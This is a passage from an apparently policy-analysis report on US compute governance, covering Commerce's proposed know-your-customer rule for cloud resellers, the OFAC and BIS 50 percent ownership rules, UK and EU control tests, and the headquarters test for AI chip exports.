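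Longer chains were a bigger problem. Suppose a US provider rents a cluster to a Singaporean reseller, which rents part of it to a Malaysian reseller, which rents it to a tenant. The provider would have to verify the Singaporean company, and the Singaporean company would have to verify the Malaysian one, but probably nobody would have to verify the tenant.

The tenant is a customer of the Malaysian company only, so it would have gone through a check only if the Malaysian company was a "foreign reseller" and therefore needed an identification program. In the explanation accompanying the proposed rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security described a foreign reseller as a foreigner with an account at a US provider. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Commerce Department Proposes KYC AI Rules for IaaS* (2024), a law firm's summary, also limits the term to companies with a formal business relationship with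 a US provider. The Malaysian company has no such account or relationship.

The rule could arguably be read more broadly. Its definition required an account but didn't specify that the account must be with a US provider. The rule also applied to providers that "enable, or otherwise allow" foreign companies to resell their products, which could include indirect resale. But only US providers had to demand identification programs from resellers, so the Singaporean company had no duty to demand one from the Malaysian company, and the US provider might not have known that the Malaysian company existed. Commerce could have closed this gap by requiring each reseller to impose the same duty on the next.

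The duty to check customers would have extended further down a chain of US resellers, because Commerce treated them as providers. In a chain of three US resellers, each would have had to check its customers, and the last could have passed the duty on to one foreign reseller. The duty would have ended at the second foreign reseller in a row. Someone who wanted to hide a tenant could therefore have set up two foreign companies, and only the first would have been required to check the second.

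The US provider might still have noticed warning signs in its access logs, such as regular logins from a country where the Singaporean company had no staff. It would then have had reason to ask questions, although a tenant can disguise its location.

### Reports on large training runs

The training reports could have reached further down the resale chain, because they would have covered any transaction "by, for, or on behalf of" a foreign person that could result in the training of a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks. A US provider would have had to report such a transaction to Commerce within 15 days. A foreign reseller would have had to report it to its US provider within 15 days, and the provider would have had to pass the report on to Commerce within 30 days of the transaction.

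The report had to give the customer's identity and payment details, its "ultimate beneficial owner", the estimated number of operations, the dates of the training run and the type of accelerator. It also had to describe how the developer protected the model's weights. In the example above, the Singaporean reseller would have had to report a training run by the Malaysian company's tenant if the reseller knew about it. But the form required details of the foreign customer, so it is unclear whether the report would have named the tenant.

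The duty depended on knowledge, which Commerce defined much as the export controls do, so a reseller could not avoid the duty by ignoring obvious signs. But a reseller that leased out bare-metal servers might honestly not know what ran on them.

Commerce's examples covered some arrangements that account checks would miss. In one, a US company trains a model for a foreign client, using machines housed in a third company's building. The US company must report the run, even though the client never rents a machine and the third company has no part in the training. In another, a US company invests in a foreign company, partly with computing credits. It must also report this if it has reason to believe that the foreign company will use the credits to train such a model.

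Commerce left the technical conditions for a reportable model to later rules. According to Heim and colleagues, the threshold in Biden's order was 10^26 operations. They point out that a developer could stay below such a threshold at each provider by starting to train a model at one and continuing at another. They suggest measuring the speed of the computing available to a customer as well as the total amount, because the developer would still need a very fast cluster at each provider.

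### Exemptions and costs

A provider could apply for an exemption from the identification program if it ran an approved program to deter abuse, which would involve watching for warning signs, such as suspicious identity documents or unusual account activity, and responding to them. Commerce would also consider whether the provider cooperated voluntarily with law enforcement and joined an industry group that shares data on threats. A provider could seek an exemption for a particular foreign reseller on similar grounds, but the training reports would remain compulsory.

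This trade makes sense for stopping hacking, because a provider may catch an attacker by its behavior without knowing its name. It makes less sense for finding the user of a resold cluster, because a tenant that pays on time and trains a model for a restricted company may never do anything that looks like a cyberattack.

The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that the rule would cost between about $271,000 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide because the agency did not know how many companies the rule would cover. The low figure is based on 25 US providers and no US resellers. The high figure also includes all 1,812 US telecommunications resellers, most of which probably don't sell cloud computing. The average annual cost per company is roughly $11,000 in the low estimate and $93,000 in the high one.

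Commerce allowed 20 minutes of a manager's time, or about $39, for each new customer account. Twenty minutes may be realistic for one person with a passport, but it seems optimistic for a company with owners in several countries. Commerce also assumed that each provider would open only 100 to 1,000 relevant accounts a year. If one of the largest providers opened a million, this step alone would cost it $39 million.

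The estimate left out what foreign resellers would spend on their own programs. Commerce could not estimate the number of these resellers because only the providers had that information. The government would at least have learned from the annual lists who the first reseller in each foreign chain was.

### Objections and later proposals

Some commenters on Commerce's first request for views, in 2021, thought identity checks would fail because skilled attackers would get around them. In 2023, according to Heim and colleagues, a federal advisory committee made a similar criticism of checks on all foreign customers and raised concerns about privacy and US competitiveness. Commerce responded to the 2021 comments mainly by letting providers adapt their checks to the risks they faced. This flexibility would help providers that wanted to find false identities, but it would do little to make reluctant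 providers look for them.

Privacy was a further concern. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) reports that the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, judged in 2024 that identity checks in the cloud conflict with privacy rules. The paper does not explain the conflict in detail. Commerce replied to earlier comments about European and Californian privacy law that the data was either unprotected or covered by exemptions. This reply was brief, given that the rule would have made providers log every access by every foreign customer, however small.

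Heim and colleagues would avoid much of this by limiting the checks to the few customers who use enough compute to build the most advanced models. They see four roles for providers: securing the machines, keeping records, verifying what customers tell them and cutting off those who break the rules. Unlike Commerce's proposal, their scheme also covers American customers. They also note that Commerce could not have stopped a foreign customer from training a dangerous model merely because someone might misuse it later. It could restrict accounts only in response to malicious cyber activity.

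A threshold reduces the cost and the intrusion on privacy, but it gives customers a reason to split their work. Commerce's proposal would have required identity checks for small accounts too. A developer who opened a hundred of them would have faced a hundred checks, and the same owner or payment card might have turned up in several.

Later work has extended the idea without solving the reseller problem. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that providers refuse large amounts of compute to unverified users and that regulators inspect the providers' records. Avellar and Grunewald propose that providers add up the operations used by each customer, check the totals against billed accelerator-hours, and report them twice a year to BIS or accredited auditors. A reseller with forty tenants could still appear in such a report as one large customer, but BIS could use the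 total to identify which resellers were big enough to be worth questioning.

Running finished models is harder to police than training them. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that checks on training usually involve a few identifiable customers running long jobs, whereas people use finished models through huge numbers of small requests, often sent by software. It also cites a researcher named Alexander, who argues that capable open-weight models, which anyone can download, make control through cloud providers partly obsolete. This is a serious objection to using the checks to prevent misuse in general, but a weaker one to checking companies that want to train the most advanced models, since those companies still need large clusters.

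The hardest objection to answer is that customers would leave US providers. Commenters in 2021 warned that restrictions on foreign accounts would drive business to foreign clouds. Commerce promised to weigh competitive harm before imposing restrictions on a person or country, but customers might also leave to avoid ordinary identity checks. Egan and Heim accept that the United States could lose business if it acted alone. They want allied countries to adopt similar checks, coordinated by an international body like FATF and backed, if necessary, by the threat of withholding US chips.

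The proposal did not cover foreign companies that owned their accelerators and ran them abroad, so a tenant that disliked a US provider's questions could have rented the same Nvidia chips from a Malaysian company that had bought them outright. Export controls can reach that company because it needs a supply of chips. The November 2026 remote-access rule does this by requiring chip suppliers to check a data center's customers.

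## The 50 percent rule in US sanctions and export control

Sanctions and export controls both depend on lists of names, so a listed company can try to keep trading through a new company that isn't listed. To prevent this, the US Treasury applies the 50 percent rule, under which it treats a company as listed if listed parties own at least half of it. BIS adopted the same test for exports in September 2025 and suspended it six weeks later under a trade truce with China.

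The 50 percent rule starts with people and companies that the government has already named and determines which other companies belong to them, whereas a bank's search for beneficial owners starts with a customer. The rule can connect a compute reseller to a named owner, but it does not apply to owners who have not been listed.

### The Treasury rule

The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) runs US financial sanctions and keeps a list of Specially Designated Nationals (SDNs). These are people and companies, usually called "blocked persons", whose property Americans must freeze and with whom they generally may not do business. Under OFAC's *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons Whose Property* (2014), a company is also blocked if one or more blocked persons own 50 percent or more of it, directly or indirectly, even if the company is not on any list.

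An entity is blocked if blocked persons own 50 percent or more of it, and since its 2014 guidance OFAC has added together the holdings of different blocked persons. If a reseller has five unconnected owners with 20 percent each, the 25 percent test misses all of them. But if three of the five are blocked persons, they own 60 percent together and the reseller is blocked. Nobody has to prove that the three have a voting agreement or even know each other.

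The rule is based on ownership, not control, and Treasury confirms in its published FAQs that a company isn't blocked just because a blocked person runs it. Americans still have to avoid dealing with that person, so they shouldn't enter a contract that the person signs for the company. OFAC also advises caution with companies in which blocked persons have a large minority stake or some other means of control, because it may list those companies later. Control could also matter under a few sanctions programs, and OFAC gave Cuba and Sudan as examples in 2014.

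Businesses can check a percentage much more easily than they can check influence, but owners can also adjust it more easily. A blocked person who owns exactly half of a company can sell 1 percent to a friend, drop below the threshold and keep running the company much as before.

### Following a chain of companies

The EU's anti-money-laundering rules multiply percentages along a chain where nobody controls the companies in between. The 50 percent rule never multiplies. It works down from the listed parties, one level at a time:

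1. Start with the names on the list.
2. Find every company in which those parties together own at least 50 percent. The rule now covers these companies too.
3. Treat the newly covered companies as if they were on the list and repeat the search, until it turns up no more companies.

At each level, the stake that counts is:

*Counted stake = direct holdings of listed parties + direct holdings of companies already covered*

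Suppose X, a listed person, owns 50 percent of company A, and A owns 50 percent of company B. The rule covers A, so A's holding in B counts in full and the rule covers B as well. Suppose instead that X owns 25 percent of A and 25 percent of B, and A and B each own 50 percent of company C. The rule covers neither A nor B, so their holdings in C do not count and the rule does not cover C. Multiplying the stakes along each chain would give X a 25 percent interest in B in the first case and in C in the second. Treasury's FAQs include both structures and reach the same conclusions about which companies the rule covers.

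| Structure | X's multiplied stake in the last company | Does the 50 percent rule cover the last company? |
|---|---|---|
| X owns 50% of A, which owns 50% of B | 25% | Yes |
| X owns 50% each of A and B, which each own 25% of C | 25% | Yes |
| X owns 25% each of A and B, which each own 50% of C | 25% | No |
| X owns 49% of A, which owns all of B | 49% | No |
| X owns 50% of a company, which owns 50% of another, and so on for four links | 6.25% | Yes |

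The results differ because the rule counts a stake of 50 percent or more in an intermediate company as full ownership and a smaller stake as none. In the fourth row, X would receive 49 of every 100 euros that B paid out in profits, yet the rule does not count X's stake. In the last row, X would receive only about 6 of every 100 euros, but the rule covers the company. The rule makes more sense as a measure of power than of money, since someone with half the votes at every level is hard to overrule.

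The EU's rules on beneficial owners have a similar control test for chains, but with different thresholds. Ana, who owns 60 percent of a holding company that owns 40 percent of a reseller, is a beneficial owner of the reseller under EU law. If Ana were a blocked person, the US rule would cover her holding company but not the reseller, because 40 percent is less than half. The EU can use a lower threshold because being a beneficial owner only puts a name in a register, whereas being blocked can put a company out of business.

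### The BIS Affiliates Rule

For most of the Entity List's history, BIS used a much narrower test. Its restrictions covered a foreign company only if BIS had named it, or if it was legally part of a named company and in the same country, so a separately incorporated subsidiary was free to buy. BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) gives the example of a listed Chinese company with a sales office in Malaysia. The restrictions did not apply to the office unless BIS had listed it too, or there was information that the goods were meant for the Chinese company.

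BIS concluded that listed companies could deceive suppliers by forming new companies abroad. It had been adding these companies by name in rule after rule, but the listed parties could always create more. Its Affiliates Rule, which took effect on September 29, 2025, extended Entity List restrictions to any foreign company at least 50 percent owned by listed parties, individually or together, directly or through other covered companies.

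The rule also applies to the Military End-User List, which names foreign companies that BIS considers military buyers, and to SDNs under certain sanctions programs. BIS did not extend it to the Unverified List, which names companies whose use of US goods BIS has been unable to check, or to people BIS has barred from exporting through denial orders.

When listed parties that face different restrictions together own at least 50 percent of a company, BIS applies the strictest owner's terms to that company. In BIS's example, Company A needs a license for everything under US export jurisdiction, and BIS presumes it will deny the application. Company B needs a license for fewer goods, and BIS decides its applications case by case. A owns 35 percent of Company C and B owns 15 percent, for a total of 50 percent, so A's terms apply to C. They would also apply if A owned 15 percent and B owned 35.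 By the same logic, a company could face the terms of a listed party that owned only 1 percent of it if other listed parties owned another 49 percent.

The Affiliates Rule extends restrictions from a listed company to its subsidiaries, but not to its parent or to sister companies under the same parent. BIS only advises caution in dealing with the parent of a listed company. A Chinese group with one listed subsidiary could therefore set up an unlisted sister company to buy servers, and the rule wouldn't apply to it.

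BIS can correct the rule's results in individual cases. A covered company can ask for an exclusion, and BIS can list a company by name even if listed parties own less than half of it. BIS also asked for comments on whether the threshold should be lower. It chose 50 percent largely because exporters already used that figure for Treasury sanctions. Using a familiar threshold should lower costs, but it doesn't show that a 45 percent stake is harmless.

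Unlike Treasury's rule, this rule doesn't cover US companies. A listed Chinese group could own all of a company in Texas, and the rule wouldn't restrict sales to that company. This is partly because export controls apply to exports, and a sale inside Texas isn't one. The company would still need a license to ship restricted goods to its listed parent, but the parent could use the chips remotely while they stay in the US. Since FinCEN has also exempted US-formed companies from reporting their owners, a US company may be a convenient way for a listed group to own accelerators.

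### Red Flag 29

BIS publishes a list of red flags, which are warning signs that an exporter must investigate before shipping. The Affiliates Rule added Red Flag 29, which applies when an exporter knows that a foreign company has a listed owner but doesn't know how much that owner holds. The exporter must find out the percentage. If it can't, it needs whatever license it would need to sell to the listed owner, unless an exception applies. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Adopts 50% “Affiliates Rule”*, knowledge includes having reason to know, so an exporter can't avoid this duty by not asking who owns the company.

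An exporter that can't determine the size of a listed owner's stake must treat it as 50 percent or more, whereas a bank that can't find an owner can record a manager instead. The exporter can apply for a license by naming the listed owner, describing its search and explaining why it couldn't find the figure. If BIS finds that listed parties own less than half, it returns the application because the rule doesn't require a license.

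Red Flag 29 is less useful when a listed owner is well hidden, because it applies only if the exporter knows or has reason to know of that owner. However, an exporter is liable under the Affiliates Rule if listed parties own half of its customer, even if it didn't know this, although BIS considers what the exporter knew when setting the penalty. Exporters therefore have a reason to keep checking ownership, but it is unclear when they have checked enough. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule* complains that BIS left open how much checking it expects. The law firm hopes that an applicant without a large compliance department could explain an unknown ownership percentage with the results of a public internet search.

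BIS expected the Affiliates Rule to produce 245 more license applications and 35 more requests for exclusion each year, which would take only about 645 hours at its figures of about half an hour per application and 15 hours per request. The estimate leaves out the larger job of researching foreign customers' owners when no license turns out to be needed. BIS argued that exporters should already be doing this research for Treasury sanctions. That argument is fair for a large bank or chipmaker, but the Entity List contains many companies that aren't SDNs, so even an exporter with a good sanctions program would have new names to trace.

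### The suspension

The rule was in force for only six weeks, and it never applied in full because a temporary license allowed many sales in allied countries and to some joint ventures with companies from the United States or those countries. BIS then suspended the whole rule for one year from November 10, 2025. The notice in the Federal Register (2025) provided for the rule to return automatically after that year.

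The suspension was part of a truce in which China, in return, suspended the export controls on rare earth minerals that it had announced in October 2025, according to National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule*. On September 23, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the truce would last another two months. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), published on November 9, the day the first suspension was due to end, kept the rule suspended through January 10, 2027. China extended its own suspensions the same day, including its suspension of export controls on 16 American entities, according to Ma (2026), in *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*.

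The rule will return in January unless BIS acts again. National Law Review warns that BIS could suspend it once more, revise it or bring it back at short notice. BIS said in September 2025 that the old standard did not adequately protect national security, and its notice extending the suspension gives no sign that its view has changed. The rule's timing now seems to depend more on trade talks than on how well the rule works.

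Lawyers disagree about what exporters must do during the suspension. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) states that the duty under Red Flag 29 continues. This seems to conflict with the BIS notices, because BIS created Red Flag 29 by amending part 732 of its regulations, and the suspension covers the rule's amendments to that part. The older red flags still apply, so an exporter that learns of a listed shareholder has good reason to ask whether the goods will end up with that shareholder. Treasury's 50 percent rule also remains in force, because the truce affected only the BIS version.

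For now, the Entity List's restrictions do not cover a separate foreign subsidiary of a company on the list unless BIS has named the subsidiary too. This gap matters less for advanced AI chips than for other goods, because BIS has a separate test for chips based on where the buyer's ultimate parent is headquartered.

### Control in UK and EU sanctions

British and European sanctions also cover companies that a sanctioned person controls without owning. Under the UK's Russia regulations, the asset freeze on a sanctioned person extends to a company if either of two conditions is met. OFSI's *Ownership and Control Test in UK Financial Sanctions Regulations* (2026), a paper from the UK Treasury's sanctions office, sets them out:

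- The person holds more than 50 percent of the shares or votes, or has the right to appoint or remove most of the board.
- It is reasonable to expect that the person could, if they chose to, get the company's affairs run as they wish, in most cases or in significant respects.

The ownership part of the UK test is weaker than the American rule. A holding of exactly half isn't enough, and OFSI's *UK Financial Sanctions FAQs* explains that the office doesn't normally add up the shares of different sanctioned people unless, for example, they have a joint arrangement or one of them controls the other's rights. A company that two sanctioned people own in equal halves could therefore fall outside the ownership test. The government is considering changing the threshold to "50 percent or more" and adding up holdings, which would bring the UK into line with the United States and the EU.

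The second condition is meant to catch such cases, and it is broad enough to cover power that a person has never used. OFSI gives the example of a sanctioned founder who transfers all his shares to three associates and resigns as a director. The associates seem to run the company without him. But an old deed lets him replace most of the board whenever he likes, so OFSI considers that he could still take control. The US rule would no longer cover the company because of his ownership, assuming the transfer was genuine and the associates were not blocked themselves.

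OFSI's example is easier than many real cases because the right to replace most of the board already meets the first condition. An investigator who found the deed would know that the condition was met. Cases are harder when no document exists and the associates do what the founder tells them.

The Court of Appeal faced this difficulty in *Mints v PJSC National Bank Trust* in 2023. A Russian bank owned almost entirely by Russia's central bank was suing in London, and the defendants argued that two sanctioned officials, President Putin and the central bank's governor, controlled it. The court thought the test was broad enough to include control through political office and asked who was "calling the shots". On that reading, Putin might control every company in Russia, and British sanctions might freeze the assets of them all.

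The UK government responded with guidance, *Ownership and control*, which rejects the idea that Putin controls the whole Russian economy merely because he is president and requires evidence about the particular company. Cleary Gottlieb's *The control test in the UK's sanctions framework* discusses *Litasco v Der Mond Oil* alongside *Mints*. In *Litasco*, the High Court also took a narrower view and looked for influence that already existed, which is difficult to reconcile with OFSI's position that unused power counts. *Applying UK Sanctions to group structures* (Steinmetz, 2026) describes finding out who is in charge as a highly factual exercise without shortcuts, which is accurate but not much help to a company deciding whether to ship an order.

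OFSI asked businesses about these problems in early 2026 and received 42 responses. *OFSI publishes insights from call for evidence on ownership and control* (O'Kane, 2026) reports that difficulties arose most often under the Russia sanctions and with state-linked companies, politically connected people and trusts. Respondents also found it costly to assess control with limited information. Businesses can be liable for a breach even if they had no reason to suspect one, and OFSI thinks this may lead some to turn away lawful customers. A control test for chip exports to China would probably have similar problems, since many Chinese companies have state shareholders or political connections.

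The EU also tests both ownership and control. If a sanctioned person owns or controls a company, that control is presumed to extend to all of the company's assets, including those of its subsidiaries. An English judge applying EU law reached that conclusion in *LLC EuroChem North-West-2 v Société Générale*. The company can rebut the presumption by showing that the sanctioned person won't benefit from the money, for instance because barriers keep the person away from the funds and out of daily operations. Steinmetz thinks British courts might adopt the same presumption for UK sanctions, but they haven't yet settled the question.

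The EU Council's guidance on sanctions lists the right to use all or part of a company's assets as a sign of control. Read literally, that could describe a tenant that leases every accelerator a company owns. Treating every lease this way would be a stretch, since any company that rented out an office would then be under its tenant's control. But a sanctioned tenant that had the use of nearly all of a reseller's chips for years would at least raise the question of control. The US rule would not cover that tenant if it held no shares in the reseller, because the rule counts only ownership.

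### What the rule finds in a compute chain

The 50 percent rule is most useful against a listed group that buys through its own subsidiaries. Suppose a listed Chinese cloud company owns 70 percent of a Singaporean holding company, which owns 60 percent of a Malaysian reseller. Multiplying the stakes gives 42 percent, but the Affiliates Rule would cover the reseller because each stake is a majority. A server maker would then need to check whether the reseller's order required a license. The rule would also cover a joint venture in which two listed groups held 30 and 20 percent, even if an unlisted partner held the other half and ran the business.

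The server maker can't apply the 50 percent rule without accurate ownership records. If nominees hold shares in the Malaysian company and nobody discloses whom they act for, the server maker may see only unlisted individuals. The Affiliates Rule makes the server maker liable if it gets the ownership wrong, but gives it no power to demand the company's bank records or search a closed register.

Minority stakes are a simpler gap. A listed group that owns 49 percent of a reseller may be its largest shareholder and main customer and supply its managers, but the Affiliates Rule still wouldn't automatically cover the reseller. BIS treats large minority holdings and shared directors as warning signs that call for more checks. One such minority stake in this trade is the listed Chinese company Inspur's stake in a server seller.

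Chinese companies that aren't listed are outside the rule however much they own. An unlisted AI developer in Beijing could own all of a reseller in Singapore, and none of that ownership would count. If BIS found evidence against the developer, it could list it, and the reseller would immediately come under the Affiliates Rule if the rule were in force. But chips that had already arrived would remain in place, and the developer could have been using them for months.

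For rented compute, the largest gap in the 50 percent rule is tenants, who need no shares in the reseller. Even a tenant on the Entity List can rent a reseller's entire stock of accelerators without changing the reseller's ownership. The Entity List's license requirements apply when a listed company is a party to the export, such as the buyer or the end user who receives the goods. A tenant that only logs in later is probably neither. The remote-access rule of November 2026 is based instead on where a data center's customers, or their ultimate parents, have their headquarters, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

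Treasury sanctions are stricter about tenants because they cover services as well as goods. A US cloud provider generally may not rent compute to a blocked person, even through an intermediary. If a blocked person rents from a reseller, the provider could check all the reseller's shareholders and find nothing wrong. It would need the reseller's customer list to identify the tenant, and then the tenant's share register to see whether blocked persons owned at least half of it.

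## The headquarters and ultimate-parent test for AI chips

Since November 17, 2023, BIS has required a license to send advanced AI chips to covered-country companies, which are those headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. The embargoed countries make up Country Group D:5 in BIS's regulations, which effectively consisted of China and 21 other countries at the end of 2023, according to BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2023). A supplier therefore needs a license to send these chips to a Singapore reseller wholly owned by an unlisted AI developer headquartered in Beijing, even though that ownership doesn't bring the reseller under the 50 percent rule.

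The exporter must identify the buyer's ultimate parent and where it is headquartered, but doesn't need to calculate an ownership percentage. This test closes a gap in the Affiliates Rule, which doesn't cover the sister companies of a listed company. If the group's ultimate parent is headquartered in China, suppliers need a license to send advanced chips to any of the sister companies, whether or not BIS has listed them.

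### The 2023 requirement

BIS created the requirement in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which revised its October 2022 controls. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), the aim was to keep Chinese companies from training AI models on servers set up in other countries. The requirement originally applied when an exporter had "knowledge" that the chips were going to a covered-country company.

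The requirement also covers many chips made outside the United States, because BIS's foreign direct product rules can apply US export controls to chips made abroad with US technology. *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*, a law firm's summary, explains that BIS extended one of these rules worldwide for chips going to covered-country companies. A chip made in Taiwan with US technology and shipped directly to Malaysia can therefore need a US license if the buyer's ultimate parent is in China.

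BIS normally refuses these licenses. According to Fenwick's *BIS Publishes New FAQs Related to Updated Advanced Computing/Supercomputing Rules*, exporters also needed licenses for some countries outside the arms-embargo group. BIS presumed it would approve those applications unless the buyer's ultimate parent was headquartered in China, in which case it presumed it would deny them.

Like the Affiliates Rule, the requirement doesn't restrict sales inside the United States, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Texas can buy chips that the company's subsidiary in Malaysia can't get without a license.

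### The May 2026 guidance

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 caused doubt about whether the headquarters-based license requirement still applied. It introduced a worldwide license requirement for the most powerful chips, and BIS moved the headquarters-based requirement for those chips into the same part of its regulations. When BIS decided in May 2025 not to enforce the rule, exporters could conclude either that only the worldwide requirement had lapsed or that both had. If both had lapsed, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia could buy Nvidia's newest chips without a license.

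BIS settled the question after a year in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), published on May 31. It stated that the 2023 requirement had remained in force and applied to covered-country companies everywhere outside the United States. Greenberg Traurig's *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits* advises exporters to identify a customer's parent before shipping because they can't rely on the customer's location. BIS kept the headquarters test in its remote-access rule of November 2026.

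Critics thought the doubt had already let many chips through. *The U.S. is closing a loophole* (Tolomia, 2026) relays Reuters' reporting on an anonymous paper that circulated in Washington before the guidance and warned that "the floodgates have quietly opened". An unnamed source in the chip supply chain told Reuters that hundreds of thousands of chips had moved through the gap. This is one person's estimate, and the true number is uncertain, but even 100,000 would be more than enough to develop an advanced model.

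A BIS spokesperson replied that the guidance clarified requirements in place since 2023 and that the bureau would continue to enforce export controls rigorously. But exporters can believe that a requirement has lapsed even when it remains in force. An Nvidia official said that the guidance didn't change the company's position because the Commerce Department had already told it about the requirement in a letter. Nvidia therefore had less reason for confusion than other exporters. But many of its chips reach buyers through server makers and distributors, which would not necessarily have learned of the requirement from a letter to Nvidia.

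Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, argued that the guidance left another gap because chip factories such as TSMC in Taiwan no longer had to look especially hard for Chinese shell companies among the customers ordering advanced chips. BIS tightened the rules for chip factories in November 2026, partly by looking at where a chip designer's ultimate parent is headquartered.

The guidance treated chips already in data centers more leniently. "Bona fide" operators whose activities were otherwise consistent with the export rules could continue to use, store, service and dispose of their chips until further notice. US rules generally forbid people to use or service goods they know were exported illegally, so without this concession a data center might have had to shut down machines that its supplier had shipped in violation of the rules.

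BIS did not define a bona fide operator or say whether the concession covers buying more chips. The concession also does not excuse the companies that made the original shipments. BIS reminded readers how to report their own violations, which Greenberg Traurig sees as a possible sign of stricter enforcement.

### What counts as a headquarters

The test depends on two terms that BIS has left largely unexplained. When BIS created the requirement, it asked the public how to define a company headquartered in a covered country or with an ultimate parent there. It has since used both terms without defining them in the FAQs published two months later, the January 2026 rule on chips for China, and the May 2026 guidance.

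The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Comments on AC/S IFR* (2024) said BIS could either use a simple test, such as the country where a company is incorporated, or weigh several kinds of connection to a country. The association preferred the simple test because an exporter could apply it using public records. It also asked whether exporters could trust a customer's website, whether they needed a certificate from each customer, and how often they should check again, since a headquarters can move without notice. In April 2024 it repeated these questions in *SIA Comments on Corrections and Clarifications IFR* (2024) because BIS had not answered them.

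A test based on incorporation would be easy to apply but easy to avoid. Many large Chinese technology groups have a top company registered in the Cayman Islands, although their executives work in China. If only registration counted, their ultimate parents would be Caymanian, and the requirement would miss some of the companies it was most obviously meant to cover. A test that considered several connections to a country would probably cover them, but exporters would have to make difficult judgments about where a company is really run, much as British businesses do when they apply the control test in sanctions law.

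The FAQs show that a company's location and its headquarters can differ. One example involves a company "located in China but headquartered in the U.S." The distinction seems reasonable for an American manufacturer's Chinese factory, but it could also help a Chinese company that moves its headquarters abroad.

Suppose an AI company in Beijing forms a new company in Singapore, which acquires all its shares. The chief executive moves to Singapore and the engineers stay in Beijing. If registration decides where a company is headquartered, the group now has a Singaporean parent, and its data center in Malaysia no longer belongs to a covered-country company. If BIS weighed several connections instead, the answer might depend on whether it gave more weight to the chief executive's location or the engineers'. The Beijing office might count as part of a company headquartered in Singapore, as in BIS's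 example of an American company. Exporters would still need a license to ship chips to Beijing, but the engineers there could use the chips in Malaysia remotely.

Some companies have good reasons to move, such as finding foreign investors or customers, and a company that has really left China may no longer pose the risk that BIS had in mind. An exporter can't easily tell such a move from one made to get chips. It is also unclear whether anyone would need a license if a Chinese group bought a Malaysian company that already owned accelerators. The requirement applies to exports, reexports and transfers within a country, but the chips would stay where they are and the same company would still own them.

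### Companies without an obvious parent

The test is clearest for a subsidiary with a single corporate owner and harder to apply to a company that a person owns directly. Suppose a businessman in Shanghai personally owns all of a reseller that has its office and managers in Singapore. The reseller has no parent company, so on a literal reading it is a Singaporean company and its supplier needs no license under this test. If the businessman held the same shares through a company in Shanghai, the supplier would need one. BIS could still argue that the reseller's headquarters is in Shanghai because he runs it from there, but this would require a definition of headquarters based on more than registration.

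It can be unclear which company is the parent of a joint venture. If a Chinese cloud company and a Malaysian property group each own half of a data center business, the business could have two ultimate parents or none. The Affiliates Rule, when in force, would clearly cover the business if the Chinese partner were on the Entity List, because a holding of exactly half is enough. The headquarters test has no such threshold. A Chinese company with a 51 percent stake would look like the parent, but the partner with 49 percent might have the right to choose the managers. The Semiconductor Industry Association asked BIS to define "control" if BIS used it to identify the ultimate parent.

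An investment fund also separates money from management. Suppose investors in China supply 90 percent of a fund's money, and a management firm in Singapore decides what to buy. An exporter that goes by the source of the money would trace the fund to China, while one that goes by who makes the decisions would trace it to Singapore. If the money came from Europe and the management firm were in Beijing, the first exporter would trace the fund to Europe and the second to China. With no published criteria, cautious exporters may refuse to sell to either fund, while others may choose whichever test allows the sale.

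### Looking for human owners instead

A search for beneficial owners would find the Shanghai businessman, since he owns far more than 25 percent of the reseller. It would also find the main owners of a company that had moved to Singapore, because moving the headquarters doesn't change who owns it. Crowell & Moring recommends an "ultimate beneficial ownership analysis" for complying with the May 2026 guidance, although the guidance concerns companies and their headquarters. Such an analysis could uncover a hidden parent company, but finding a Chinese shareholder wouldn't by itself mean that the exporter needed a license.

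For large companies, the headquarters test works better than a search for beneficial owners. If a Chinese group is state-owned or has many small shareholders, that search may produce only a manager's name. An exporter applying the headquarters test can ignore the shareholders and needs to establish only that the group is run from China, which is usually public knowledge.

A search for human owners would also require BIS to decide which people count. If it chose citizenship, a Chinese citizen who had lived in Singapore for 20 years would count and a Singaporean living in Shanghai would not. Choosing residence would reverse this, and an owner could avoid the rule by moving. The headquarters test avoids judging people by nationality, but for the same reason it can miss a company owned directly by a person. Both approaches are vulnerable to nominees, who can hide a parent company as easily as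 a person.

BIS now partly combines the two approaches. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that, under the November 2026 rule, chip suppliers should keep records of whether a foreign data center checks its customers for direct or indirect ownership or control by persons related to covered countries. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the license requirement itself as covering companies that individuals in those countries own or control. Morrison Foerster's description of that requirement mentions only headquarters and ultimate parents. The difference matters for the Shanghai businessman, whose company might fail a data center's ownership check without being a covered-country company.

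### Remote users of chips in China

The 2023 requirement mainly concerned companies that received chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that the requirement did not specify whether chips were "for" a company that only rented time on them. BIS addressed remote users more directly in January 2026, when it began considering applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China.

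BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for these exports. A chip qualifies only if its total processing performance (TPP), BIS's measure of computing power, is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Exports of a given chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the amount shipped to US customers, and an independent US laboratory must test samples from each shipment.

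Oddly, the rule is stricter on Chinese companies' data centers abroad than on those in China. BIS will consider an application to send H200s to a Chinese company's data center in Shanghai, but it still applies a presumption of denial if the same company's data center is in Malaysia. BIS gave no reason for the difference.

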